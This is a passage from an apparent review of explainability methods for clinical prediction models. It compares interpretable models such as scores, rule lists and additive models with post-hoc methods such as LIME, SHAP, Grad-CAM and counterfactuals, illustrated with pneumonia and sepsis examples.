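They calculate an imitation's fidelity in the same way as its accuracy, but compare its predictions with *b*'s instead of with the recorded outcomes. A tree with perfect fidelity to the pneumonia networks would therefore repeat anything the networks had wrongly learned about asthma, which is what someone checking them would want.

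The list already contains the distinctions between local and global explanations and between built-in and post-hoc ones. Guidotti and colleagues identified model dependence by looking at how the methods worked. Trepan, published in 1996 to explain neural networks, queries a network and fits a decision tree to its outputs. It uses nothing specific to neural networks, so it could in principle explain any model.

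Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare*, reduced the scheme to a grid with two rows, model-specific and model-agnostic, and two columns, global and local. They left out models for images and free text. A regression formula is global and model-specific, while the branch of a decision tree that applies to one patient is local and model-specific. A simple model that imitates a black box for all patients is global and model-agnostic. SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, is local and model-agnostic.

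Stiglic and colleagues acknowledged that some methods do not fit into a single cell. One of these, MUSE, produced one set of if-then rules for a whole network that diagnosed depression and another for a subgroup defined by features that a clinician selected, such as smoking. A subgroup is larger than one patient but smaller than the population, so the method does not fit neatly into either column.

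Markus and colleagues went further and turned their classification into a guide for choosing a method:

1. Decide how important explainability is compared with predictive performance. If it does not matter, use the best-performing model. If it is essential, train an inherently interpretable one.
2. If explainability is only somewhat important, compare a complex model with an interpretable one, and keep the interpretable model unless it performs substantially worse.
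3. If the complex model wins, decide whether fidelity or ease of understanding matters more. To check the model or discover something new, choose fidelity and build a simpler model that imitates the black box. To manage social interaction, choose ease of understanding and use attributions or examples.

The second step is sensible because it makes developers test whether they need a black box. The third is more doubtful because an imitation contains enough information to compute its own output, but not necessarily the black box's, so developers still have to measure how well the two agree. A doctor who justifies a treatment with an easy but unfaithful explanation also gives the patient false grounds for accepting it. Markus and colleagues describe their guide as a proposal that needs evaluation.

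By 2021, there were so many classifications that researchers were surveying them. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, merged more than 50 surveys into a single scheme. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared 11 papers from 2019 to 2021 and found that stage, scope and model dependence were the only distinctions they broadly shared. Some of the papers also sorted methods by how they extract information from the model, others by what they produce, and others along several separate dimensions. A fourth group combined all three approaches.

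Speith is most critical of the mixed schemes. Several list "visual explanation" and "local explanation" as alternatives, although a heat map of one patient's scan is both. Adding more dimensions solves this problem, but one paper proposed over 30, which is too many to give an overview. Speith's own scheme keeps the shared distinctions, adds dimensions for how a method works, its result and its output format, and lets a method have several values on one dimension. It has no separate dimension for audience or time, though Speith argues that the format affects whom an explanation suits and how quickly they can read it.

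### Where the classifications conflict

Surveys can classify a method differently even when they agree on what it does, as with LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one patient and reports the features with the most weight in that simple model. Guidotti and colleagues classify it as feature importance, based on its output. Markus and colleagues classify it as a model-based explanation, based on the simple model, and note that this differs from Guidotti's classification. Both descriptions are true, and Speith's scheme allows for both.

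The conflict over attention weights is more serious. Some neural networks use these numbers to scale parts of their input while computing a prediction. Innani and colleagues classify them as intrinsic because they are part of that computation, whereas Padmanabhan and colleagues list them as post-hoc. A network keeps processing its input after applying the weights, so a heavily weighted region of a slide may have little effect on the final prediction. The weights therefore need a test of faithfulness, but a reader who sees them called "intrinsic" might assume that they need none, like the formula of a simple score.

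Recent medical reviews mostly keep the three shared distinctions but do not use the same terms for them. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (June 2026) at one point uses "scope" for the difference between model-specific and model-agnostic methods, while Innani and colleagues use it for the difference between local and global explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) adopts a scheme that includes "data explainability", a category most other schemes lack, for methods that help people understand the data behind a model. It assigned 20 papers to this category, 23 to explanations from the model itself and 51 to post-hoc methods.

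### What each audience asks for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care doctors imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency doctors imagined a model giving a high-risk ranking to a patient who looked well.

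The doctors saw explainability mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had led to a prediction, so that they could compare these with their own judgement. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of a patient's history. They could accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it performed poorly. They asked how certain each prediction was, partly because they already received too many alarms. They liked the idea of seeing similar past patients to help with diagnosis, but not when time was short, and some pointed out that patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways.

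*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports a different list from Dutch clinicians, based on 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from and which patients it included, to judge whether the model applied to a given patient. They found the AUC difficult and asked for clinically meaningful performance measures. They also wanted specific warnings about misuse, and brief information within their existing software, with more detail on request.

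The researchers describe a case in which such a warning might have helped. Developers built INFLUENCE, a Dutch breast-cancer tool, to estimate the risk of recurrence in patients who had completed curative treatment. When others used it to help choose initial treatment, it gave inadequate recommendations. An accurate list of the features behind each prediction would not have revealed that the tool was meant for different patients.

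The difference from the Toronto findings may be partly due to the questions asked. Tonekaboni and colleagues asked about a surprising alarm, which tends to make clinicians ask "why this patient?". The Dutch team asked what information should accompany a model and showed participants three documentation templates, which would tend to steer them towards documentation. Neither group was a random sample. The Toronto doctors already knew about machine-learning tools, and 18 of the 26 clinicians the Dutch team invited declined.

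*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, November 2026) reanalyses the same Dutch interviews and questions the original study's assumption that clinicians would use AI safely if they had more and better information. Clinicians talked about how to act on an output within their usual work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also learned what a system could do by trying it out, and reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors. Because the reanalysis draws on the same 16 people, it reinterprets the first study's findings but does not independently confirm them.

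These interviews show less about what developers themselves need, because the researchers asked the AI experts what clinicians should be told. Speith reports a proposal by Langer and colleagues, who reasoned about what other audiences might need. Developers may prefer model-specific methods that expose a model's internals. People affected by a decision, such as patients, may want a local explanation that could reveal discrimination against them, and regulators may want a global one that could reveal it across a population. Markus and colleagues think counterfactuals would be easy for doctors and patients to discuss. These suggestions are plausible, but they are not reports of what patients or regulators have asked for.

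Regulators have, however, published requirements and guidance. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose a system's use, purpose and limitations, and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration in January 2025 sets out seven steps for assessing a model's credibility. The European disclosures are more like the Dutch clinicians' list than a heat map or a table of feature weights.

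## Models simple enough to read directly

A clinician can read some models without a separate explanation, because their form shows how each feature changes the prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues put regression, decision trees and rule-based models in this group and compare them with clinical scoring systems. These models work best on structured data, meaning tables with one row per patient and one column per named feature.

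### Scores, rules and trees

A scoring system such as CRB-65 is a linear model with few features and whole-number weights. Doctors have built hundreds of them by hand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin notes that the obvious automatic method, rounding the weights of a logistic regression, tends to give inaccurate scores. An algorithm called RiskSLIM instead searches for good whole-number weights from the start. It allows only weights from −10 to 10 and minimises the following total:

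prediction error + λ × number of features used

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much extra error is acceptable for each feature removed. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before the team turned to RiskSLIM.

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a patient determines the prediction. CORELS, another algorithm from Rudin's group, finds the list with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when the rule reduces training error by at least one percentage point. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes a stricter form, the falling rule list, in which the estimated risk must drop from each rule to the next. The patients at highest risk match the first rules, so a doctor checks the fewest conditions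 for the most urgent cases. The method's developers used a falling rule list to predict whether breast masses were malignant.

A decision tree also uses conditions, but the result of each one determines which is checked next. Most tree-building algorithms choose the condition that helps most at each step and never revise that choice. According to Rudin, such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

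### The additive formula

Scores and rules usually divide a measurement into ranges, which loses detail. Medical experts on the pneumonia project split age into ten ranges, from 18–39 to 89 and over, and split the other continuous measurements similarly. When Caruana and colleagues gave their additive model these ranges instead of the original values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

A generalised additive model avoids this loss by fitting a curve to each feature. The version that Caruana and colleagues used also has terms for pairs of features:

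log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

- The left side is the log-odds of the outcome, where p is its predicted probability. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and negative values mean less than 50%.
- β₀, the intercept, is a starting score that is the same for every patient.
- f₁(x₁) is the score for the patient's value of the first feature, such as age. A reader can look it up on a graph. In logistic regression every such graph is a straight line, but here it can bend or jump.
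- f₁₂(x₁, x₂) is an extra score for a combination of two features, which a reader can look up on a coloured grid.

The training program first fits the single-feature graphs. It then ranks all possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they account for, and keeps the best ones. For the pneumonia model, it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs. One of them combined age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among patients without cancer, risk rose with age. Separate graphs for age and cancer could not have shown this reversal.

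### Editing the asthma term

Suppose a small pneumonia model has an intercept of −3. An 80-year-old patient with asthma gets +1.2 for age, −0.5 for asthma and 0 for everything else. The total is −2.3, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^2.3) turns this into a risk of death of 9.1%. Without the asthma term, the total is −1.8 and the risk is 14.2%.

A clinician can inspect every step of this sum. The asthma term multiplies the odds of death by about 0.61 for every patient, but its effect on the probability of death depends on the other terms. For a younger patient whose other terms are all 0, it lowers that probability only from 4.7% to 2.9%.

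Deleting the term gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients without it. A doctor who thinks asthma raises the risk could instead set the term to +0.3, which would give the 80-year-old a predicted risk of 18.2%. However, the records cannot show whether +0.3 is right, because the hospitals had treated their asthma patients so intensively.

Correlated features make such edits less reliable. Suppose the records also list inhaler prescriptions, and nearly all patients with asthma have one. Training might then assign −0.25 each to asthma and the inhaler. The prediction for the 80-year-old is still 9.1%, but deleting the asthma term now raises it only to 11.4%. If the developers delete asthma and retrain the model, the inhaler term may change to −0.5 and bring the predicted risk back to 9.1%.

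Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that this problem is general. If other features can reproduce one feature's curve, a developer can add an amount to one graph and subtract it from the others without changing any prediction. On simulated data, they fitted additive models to two different sets of three features. The models' average errors were close (0.528 and 0.539), although one model attributed part of the outcome to a feature the other did not contain. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) adds that when two features are strongly correlated, noise in the data can greatly affect how a model divides the credit between them.

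In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) introduced GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors redraw the graphs and see which patients an edit affects. They tried it on the pneumonia model, which gave patients over 100 a much lower risk than slightly younger patients. The team raised the curve for the oldest patients, which affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004 because the edited model wrongly predicted death for two more survivors. The program also showed that the edit affected women disproportionately.

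Wang and colleagues also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model predicted lower risk when blood pressure was very low, which contradicts medical knowledge. Few children had such readings, and the lowest were probably measurement errors, but the physician on the team raised the predicted risk anyway because a false alarm is safer than a missed case. The physician was therefore deciding which mistakes the model should make, as well as correcting a pattern. One data scientist who tested GAM Changer, the editing program, on a loan model worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The program records every edit and can reverse it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee that every edit will be harmless.

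### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case against relying on explained black boxes runs as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box. If it reproduced everything the black box computes, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. On structured data with meaningful features, readable models often predict as well as black boxes.
3. When the stakes are high, a flawed or needlessly complicated model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.
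4. Developers should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin suggests a rule to match: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

To support the first premise, she points out that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when. Even a simple model that matched every prediction of a pneumonia network could give the wrong reason for the network's output, for example by relying on inhaler prescriptions where the network relies on the asthma diagnosis. But an explanation that the patient's age made no difference can be true even if it leaves out most of what the network computes, so the premise proves less than it may seem to. Experiments are needed to find out how often explanations are false and not just incomplete.

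The third premise is easy to accept in medicine, so the argument depends mainly on the second. Rudin gives a theoretical reason to believe it. A limited data set usually allows many different models to predict almost equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. This gives developers a reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee that they will find it.

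She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. The odd heart-rate graph gave the pneumonia researchers a similar opportunity.

### Accuracy on tables, images and text

Caruana and colleagues compared readable and black-box models on two clinical datasets. The second came from a large hospital and had 3,956 features per patient. The team trained the models on 195,901 patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and tested them on 100,823.

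| Model | Readable form | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, which combines many small models | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise terms performed as well as or better than both black boxes, but logistic regression did clearly worse on the second task. Readable models therefore vary too much in accuracy to be judged as a group. The comparison is also limited because it did not include a deep neural network and some of the researchers had developed the additive method themselves.

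Broader comparisons mostly support Rudin's view for tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 data sets, 25 of them from health and biomedicine, and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, though this advantage shrank over time. But the networks were rarely strong models, and 70% of those whose number of hidden layers was reported had only one. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven other common models on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

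On tabular data, boosted trees are a harder comparison for simple models than deep networks are. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees and, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), generally outperform deep networks on such data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found that their additive model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a large benchmark. They also compared it with LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program, on test data that differed from the training data, and report that the additive structure helped. A similar benefit in medicine would matter to a hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere, but the benchmark is not specific to medicine.

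Averages can hide large losses on particular data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores from 0 to 1 for how well models identified each class. On one non-clinical table, logistic regression scored 0.782 and boosted trees 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476 and boosted trees 0.942, while a single decision tree reached 0.844. A hospital therefore has to compare several kinds of readable model with a strong black box on its own data, because it cannot rely on the general finding that there is no strict trade-off.

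Readable models are much harder to build for images. A short rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in this field. Her alternative is a prototype network, which during training selects parts of the training images as typical examples of each class. It measures how closely parts of a new image resemble these examples and adds up the weighted similarities to reach a prediction. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues built them from, but she illustrates this with bird species, not medical scans. Grote cites a 2021 study by Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues that took a case-based approach to breast masses on mammograms. Like a heat map, even an accurate prototype network shows a doctor which patches mattered but not which of their properties did.

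The clinical evidence on text comes from models whose developers had already turned the words into features. In the sepsis model, 83 of the 90 features recorded whether a word such as "fever" appeared in the child's main complaint, and the AUC was 0.865. The features for predicting return to hospital included summaries of doctors' notes, and the additive model came within 0.001 of LogitBoost on that task. But both models received the same prepared features, so the result does not show how either would compare with a network that reads the full notes. Rudin's second premise is therefore well supported for clinical tables, but not yet for scans and free text.

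### What a readable model can hide

A model can be too large to understand as a whole even if each term is readable. The model for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting them by how much each one adds to a particular patient's risk, since usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. For one patient at very high risk, four of the top six terms counted recent or past hospital stays. However, anyone approving the whole model would still have to check thousands of graphs.

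Individual graphs can also be too complicated. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the grids for pairs of features often have such irregular contours that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike restricted each pair to a simple smooth shape, and the resulting models were nearly as accurate as the usual models with pairs on six data sets.

Readers may also mistake the graphs for causal explanations. The pneumonia model's risk curve jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump by changing people's insurance and access to care, but they cannot rule out chance or correlated features. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) adds that whether a model is correct depends on its use. The unedited pneumonia model would suit a health insurer, which needs to predict patients' outcomes under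 normal care, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs a repaired version.

Rudin replies that a predictive model is not a description of causes. She even considers it an advantage that small changes in the data can produce a very different tree or set of weights, because when many models are equally accurate, an expert can choose the one that makes most sense. This is a good reason to let clinicians help choose a model, but if they pick one because it fits their beliefs, that fit is no evidence that the beliefs are true. Zhang and colleagues prefer to show experts several equally accurate models instead of one.

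Finally, a simple model can mislead by leaving things out. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary for the science society AAAS, Caruana explains why the 1990s pneumonia team missed the misleading patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The rule program had learned no rules about them, so the doctors had nothing to notice. Caruana believes the neural network had learned both patterns.

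In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote compares interpretability by design with post-hoc explanation and with reliabilism, which bases trust in a model on its proven reliability, and judges interpretability by design the most promising of the three. The missing pneumonia rules are compatible with that view, since another readable model, the additive one, revealed the patterns. They do count against choosing the shortest model available, because a few rules can be easy to read and still omit a danger in the data.

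## Methods that explain a model after training

Developers who keep a black-box model, for instance to interpret scans, can explain its predictions with a post-hoc method. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no method for attributing a prediction to features is free of assumptions. For example, someone has to choose a reference patient for comparison, and the resulting numbers are meaningful only relative to that choice.

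### LIME: a simple model around one patient

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, relies on the fact that even a complicated curve can look nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a note or patches of similar pixels in a scan.
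2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some parts removed at random. In an image, LIME greys out the removed patches.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its predictions.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the predictions, using only a few of the parts, and report its weights as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises this total:

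L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight. L therefore measures how badly g approximates f near the patient. Ω(g) penalizes complexity and can rule out any g with more than a set number of parts.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME's output with a patient whom a model has labelled as having flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this list with what they know. The list can also expose faulty data. The researchers cite a data set in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome in both the training and validation data. An accuracy test could not have revealed the problem, but the ID number would have appeared among the reasons for a prediction.

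LIME's weights describe the linear model, which may imitate the black box poorly. If the black box's predictions are strongly non-linear even for inputs close to the patient's, no linear model will match them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. Removing patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is everywhere in the image. Nor could it explain a network that responded to the overall exposure of a chest X-ray.

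Someone also has to decide how close to the patient a copy must be to count. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) shows that local models can give widely varying estimates of importance even when there is only one feature. For example, the additive pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps at age 67, so for a patient of that age, a local model fitted to a narrow range of ages would have a steeper slope than one fitted to a wide range.

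The random copies add further uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this randomness because it weights the copies. A hospital can check whether an explanation changes by running LIME again with new copies, which is quick for tabular data. In 2016, a laptop took less than three seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 copies, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

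The 2026 primer by Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrates LIME for tabular data with a heart disease model built from 1,189 records with 11 features each. The researchers held out no patients to test the model.

### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) produces numbers that add up to the black box's prediction, whereas LIME's weights need not. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first applying the formula to model predictions in 2010. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP from the formula.

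Consider a model that predicts sepsis from two features, high blood lactate and confusion. Its expected risk is 10% when neither feature is known, 30% when only the high lactate is known, 20% when only the confusion is known, and 60% when both are known. A patient with both therefore has a predicted risk 50 percentage points above the starting value. How much of this rise belongs to lactate depends on which feature becomes known first, so the Shapley calculation averages over both orders:

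| Order | Points for lactate | Points for confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 (from 10% to 30%) | 30 (from 30% to 60%) |
| Confusion first | 40 (from 20% to 60%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Lactate receives 30 points and confusion 20, which add up to the 50-point rise. For any number of features, the contribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

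- F is the set of all features, and |F| is how many there are.
- S is a set of features that does not include i. The sum runs over every such set.
- v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known.
- The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the sepsis example it is always 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula meets three conditions. First, the contributions and the starting value must add up to the prediction. Second, a missing feature must receive a contribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are included, its contribution must not fall. This result is often a reason to prefer SHAP, but it applies only after someone has decided how to calculate v(S).

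Calculating Shapley values exactly quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Two features form four sets, but the 46 features of the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP tries only a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results. It is a version of LIME with the weights chosen so that the model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

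The two SHAP values in the sepsis example also do not show how the features work together. Lactate alone adds 20 points and confusion alone adds 10. The other 20 points appear only when both are known, and the formula splits them equally. A second model could have an expected risk of 40% for lactate alone and 30% for confusion alone, with the same 10% when neither is known and 60% when both are. Its two effects simply add up, but SHAP would again give 30 and 20, so a doctor who saw only these values could not tell the models apart.

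### What it means for a feature to be absent

The calculation requires a risk for patients whose lactate is known but whose confusion is not. The sepsis model cannot run without a value for confusion, so SHAP fills in values and averages the predictions. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) names two ways of choosing these values as by far the most popular. Suppose that, when lactate is high, the model predicts a 60% risk for confused patients and 20% for the rest.

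- The marginal choice takes values for confusion from all patients, whatever their lactate. If a quarter of all patients are confused, the expected risk is ¼ × 60% + ¾ × 20% = 30%, as in the example.
- The conditional choice takes values only from patients who also have high lactate. If half of them are confused, the expected risk is ½ × 60% + ½ × 20% = 40%.

The choice can also change the figure for confusion alone, so the same model can have two different explanations for the same patient. Marginal and conditional figures are sure to agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in medicine.

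The marginal choice can combine values that never occur together, such as one person's very large waist with another's very low body mass index (BMI). The model has seen no such patients in training, so its predictions for them mean little. The conditional choice avoids this, but it can credit a feature that the model does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, demonstrated this with survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. BMI was not in the model and received no marginal credit, but it received conditional credit because it is correlated with the other features.

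Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model, but prefer conditional values, which spread credit across related features, for learning about the world. They tested this second use on gene measurements from patients with leukaemia, using a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. But the team obtained a similar benefit with marginal values by training a different linear model that spread its weights across related genes.

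A hospital that wants to check a clinical model should therefore usually start with marginal values. Conditional values may help reveal whether the model depends indirectly on a variable its developers left out, such as ethnicity, although a simple check of correlations could also do this.

Papers that report SHAP values may treat absent features differently. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but their practical shortcut assumes that features are independent, which gives marginal values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions, some of which set every absent feature to a fixed value such as zero or the average. Zero would be an unrealistic reference point for lactate, because no living patient has a lactate of zero.

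### Why an attribution is not a cause

The 30 points attributed to lactate describe how the model's prediction responds to the lactate value. They do not show that lactate causes sepsis, or that lowering it would reduce the patient's risk by 30 points. Lactate often rises because the patient is already seriously ill. A drug that lowered lactate without treating the infection would lower the predicted risk but might not help the patient.

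SHAP would likewise report asthma as protective in the pneumonia model, which describes the model correctly even though asthma does not protect patients with pneumonia. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, which applies SHAP to emergency triage records, adds that the importance SHAP assigns to two strongly correlated features can shift between them from one patient to another, or when developers retrain the model.

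Some clinical tools already display SHAP contributions. *Development and validation of an interpretable predictive model for mismatch* presents a web tool that predicts whether an ultrasound diagnosis of a growth beneath the lining of the bowel will disagree with the laboratory diagnosis. Clinicians enter the patient's features and see the SHAP contributions ranked by size. Other models are further from use. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study of patients at one centre in Vietnam, describes building its model into health records as a future goal that depends on testing at other centres.

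### Gradients and Grad-CAM

For images, LIME and SHAP need many runs of the network. Gradient methods are faster because they use the network's internal calculations. The simplest, which Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) describe in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, gives pixel i the value |∂S/∂xᵢ|, which is how fast the score S for a diagnosis changes as the pixel changes slightly. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the resulting map does not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

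A gradient also measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input, which can differ from how much that input contributed to the output. Suppose a network's pneumonia score rises as a patch of lung gets whiter and then levels off. On a scan where the patch is already very white, a slight change in whiteness doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero even though the patch is the reason the score is high.

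Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline input x′, often a black image, and changing it gradually into the real one:

contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average gradient for pixel i along the way

The contributions add up to the difference between the score for the real image and the score for the baseline. But any pixel that matches the baseline has a contribution of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so with a black baseline, an explanation for a collapsed lung could assign almost no contribution to the dark area where air has escaped.

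The method also works on time series. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, applied it to a neural network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The data came from 284,302 hospital admissions and had 55 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The baseline was the median of 100 training records. In one example, the oxygen concentration a patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission scored 4.5 standard deviations above the average contribution. This score identifies both the measurement and the time, but because it is rescaled, a clinician cannot see from it how many points of risk the measurement added. Clinicians saw these explanations only in a study with five synthetic cases.

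Grad-CAM produces a coarser heat map for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate the heat map in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A¹, A², and so on from the last convolutional layer.
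2. For each map Aᵏ, calculate the gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to every cell, and average these gradients to get one weight, αₖ.
3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero: heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge the result and lay it over the image.

Grad-CAM doesn't require rebuilding or retraining the network. An earlier method, CAM, worked only on networks with a particular final structure. In one comparison, a network rebuilt for CAM misclassified about 33% of images, against 30% for the original. Grad-CAM also separates classes better than plain gradient maps, which look almost the same for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals.

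Grad-CAM's heat maps have a low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the last feature maps have only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The colours look smooth only because the map is enlarged to fit the image. Step 3 removes regions that counted against the diagnosis, so a radiologist cannot see what lowered the network's score for it. Grad-CAM can also draw a map for any diagnosis, even one to which the network assigns a very low probability, so a bright patch on a map for pneumonia does not mean that the network predicted pneumonia.

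### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the prediction

To generate a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change to a patient's data that would produce a chosen prediction. They minimise:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new prediction f(x′) is from the target y′, and the second, d, measures how far the altered data x′ are from the real data x. The program holds the model fixed, adjusts x′, and raises λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and add up the results. This tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the explanation short.

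Wachter and colleagues tried counterfactual explanations on the diabetes model mentioned earlier, a neural network with eight features. For one woman, changing her glucose concentration to 158.3 and her insulin level to 160.5 was enough to bring the risk score to 0.51. This counterfactual does not show how the network works, and other changes might have had the same effect. They therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals.

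A counterfactual can be true but useless to the patient if it describes a change the patient cannot make. The predicted risk for the 80-year-old with asthma in the previous section would have fallen from 9.1% to 2.9% if the patient had been much younger. The diabetes network likewise uses age and the number of past pregnancies, neither of which a patient can reduce.

Unchangeable features can still matter to someone checking the model. In another of Wachter and colleagues' examples, a network predicted law students' grades, and some counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether the prediction depends on race, because it describes only some of the features that affect the prediction.

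Acting on a counterfactual could be dangerous. Brown and colleagues generated counterfactuals for their hospital time series by replacing as few of a patient's features as possible with values from other patients. The model would have put one patient below the high-risk threshold if the patient had had a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplemental oxygen. But patients receive extra oxygen because they are ill, and turning it down could kill them. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no causal model, and suggest that medical experts choosing a treatment might need one.

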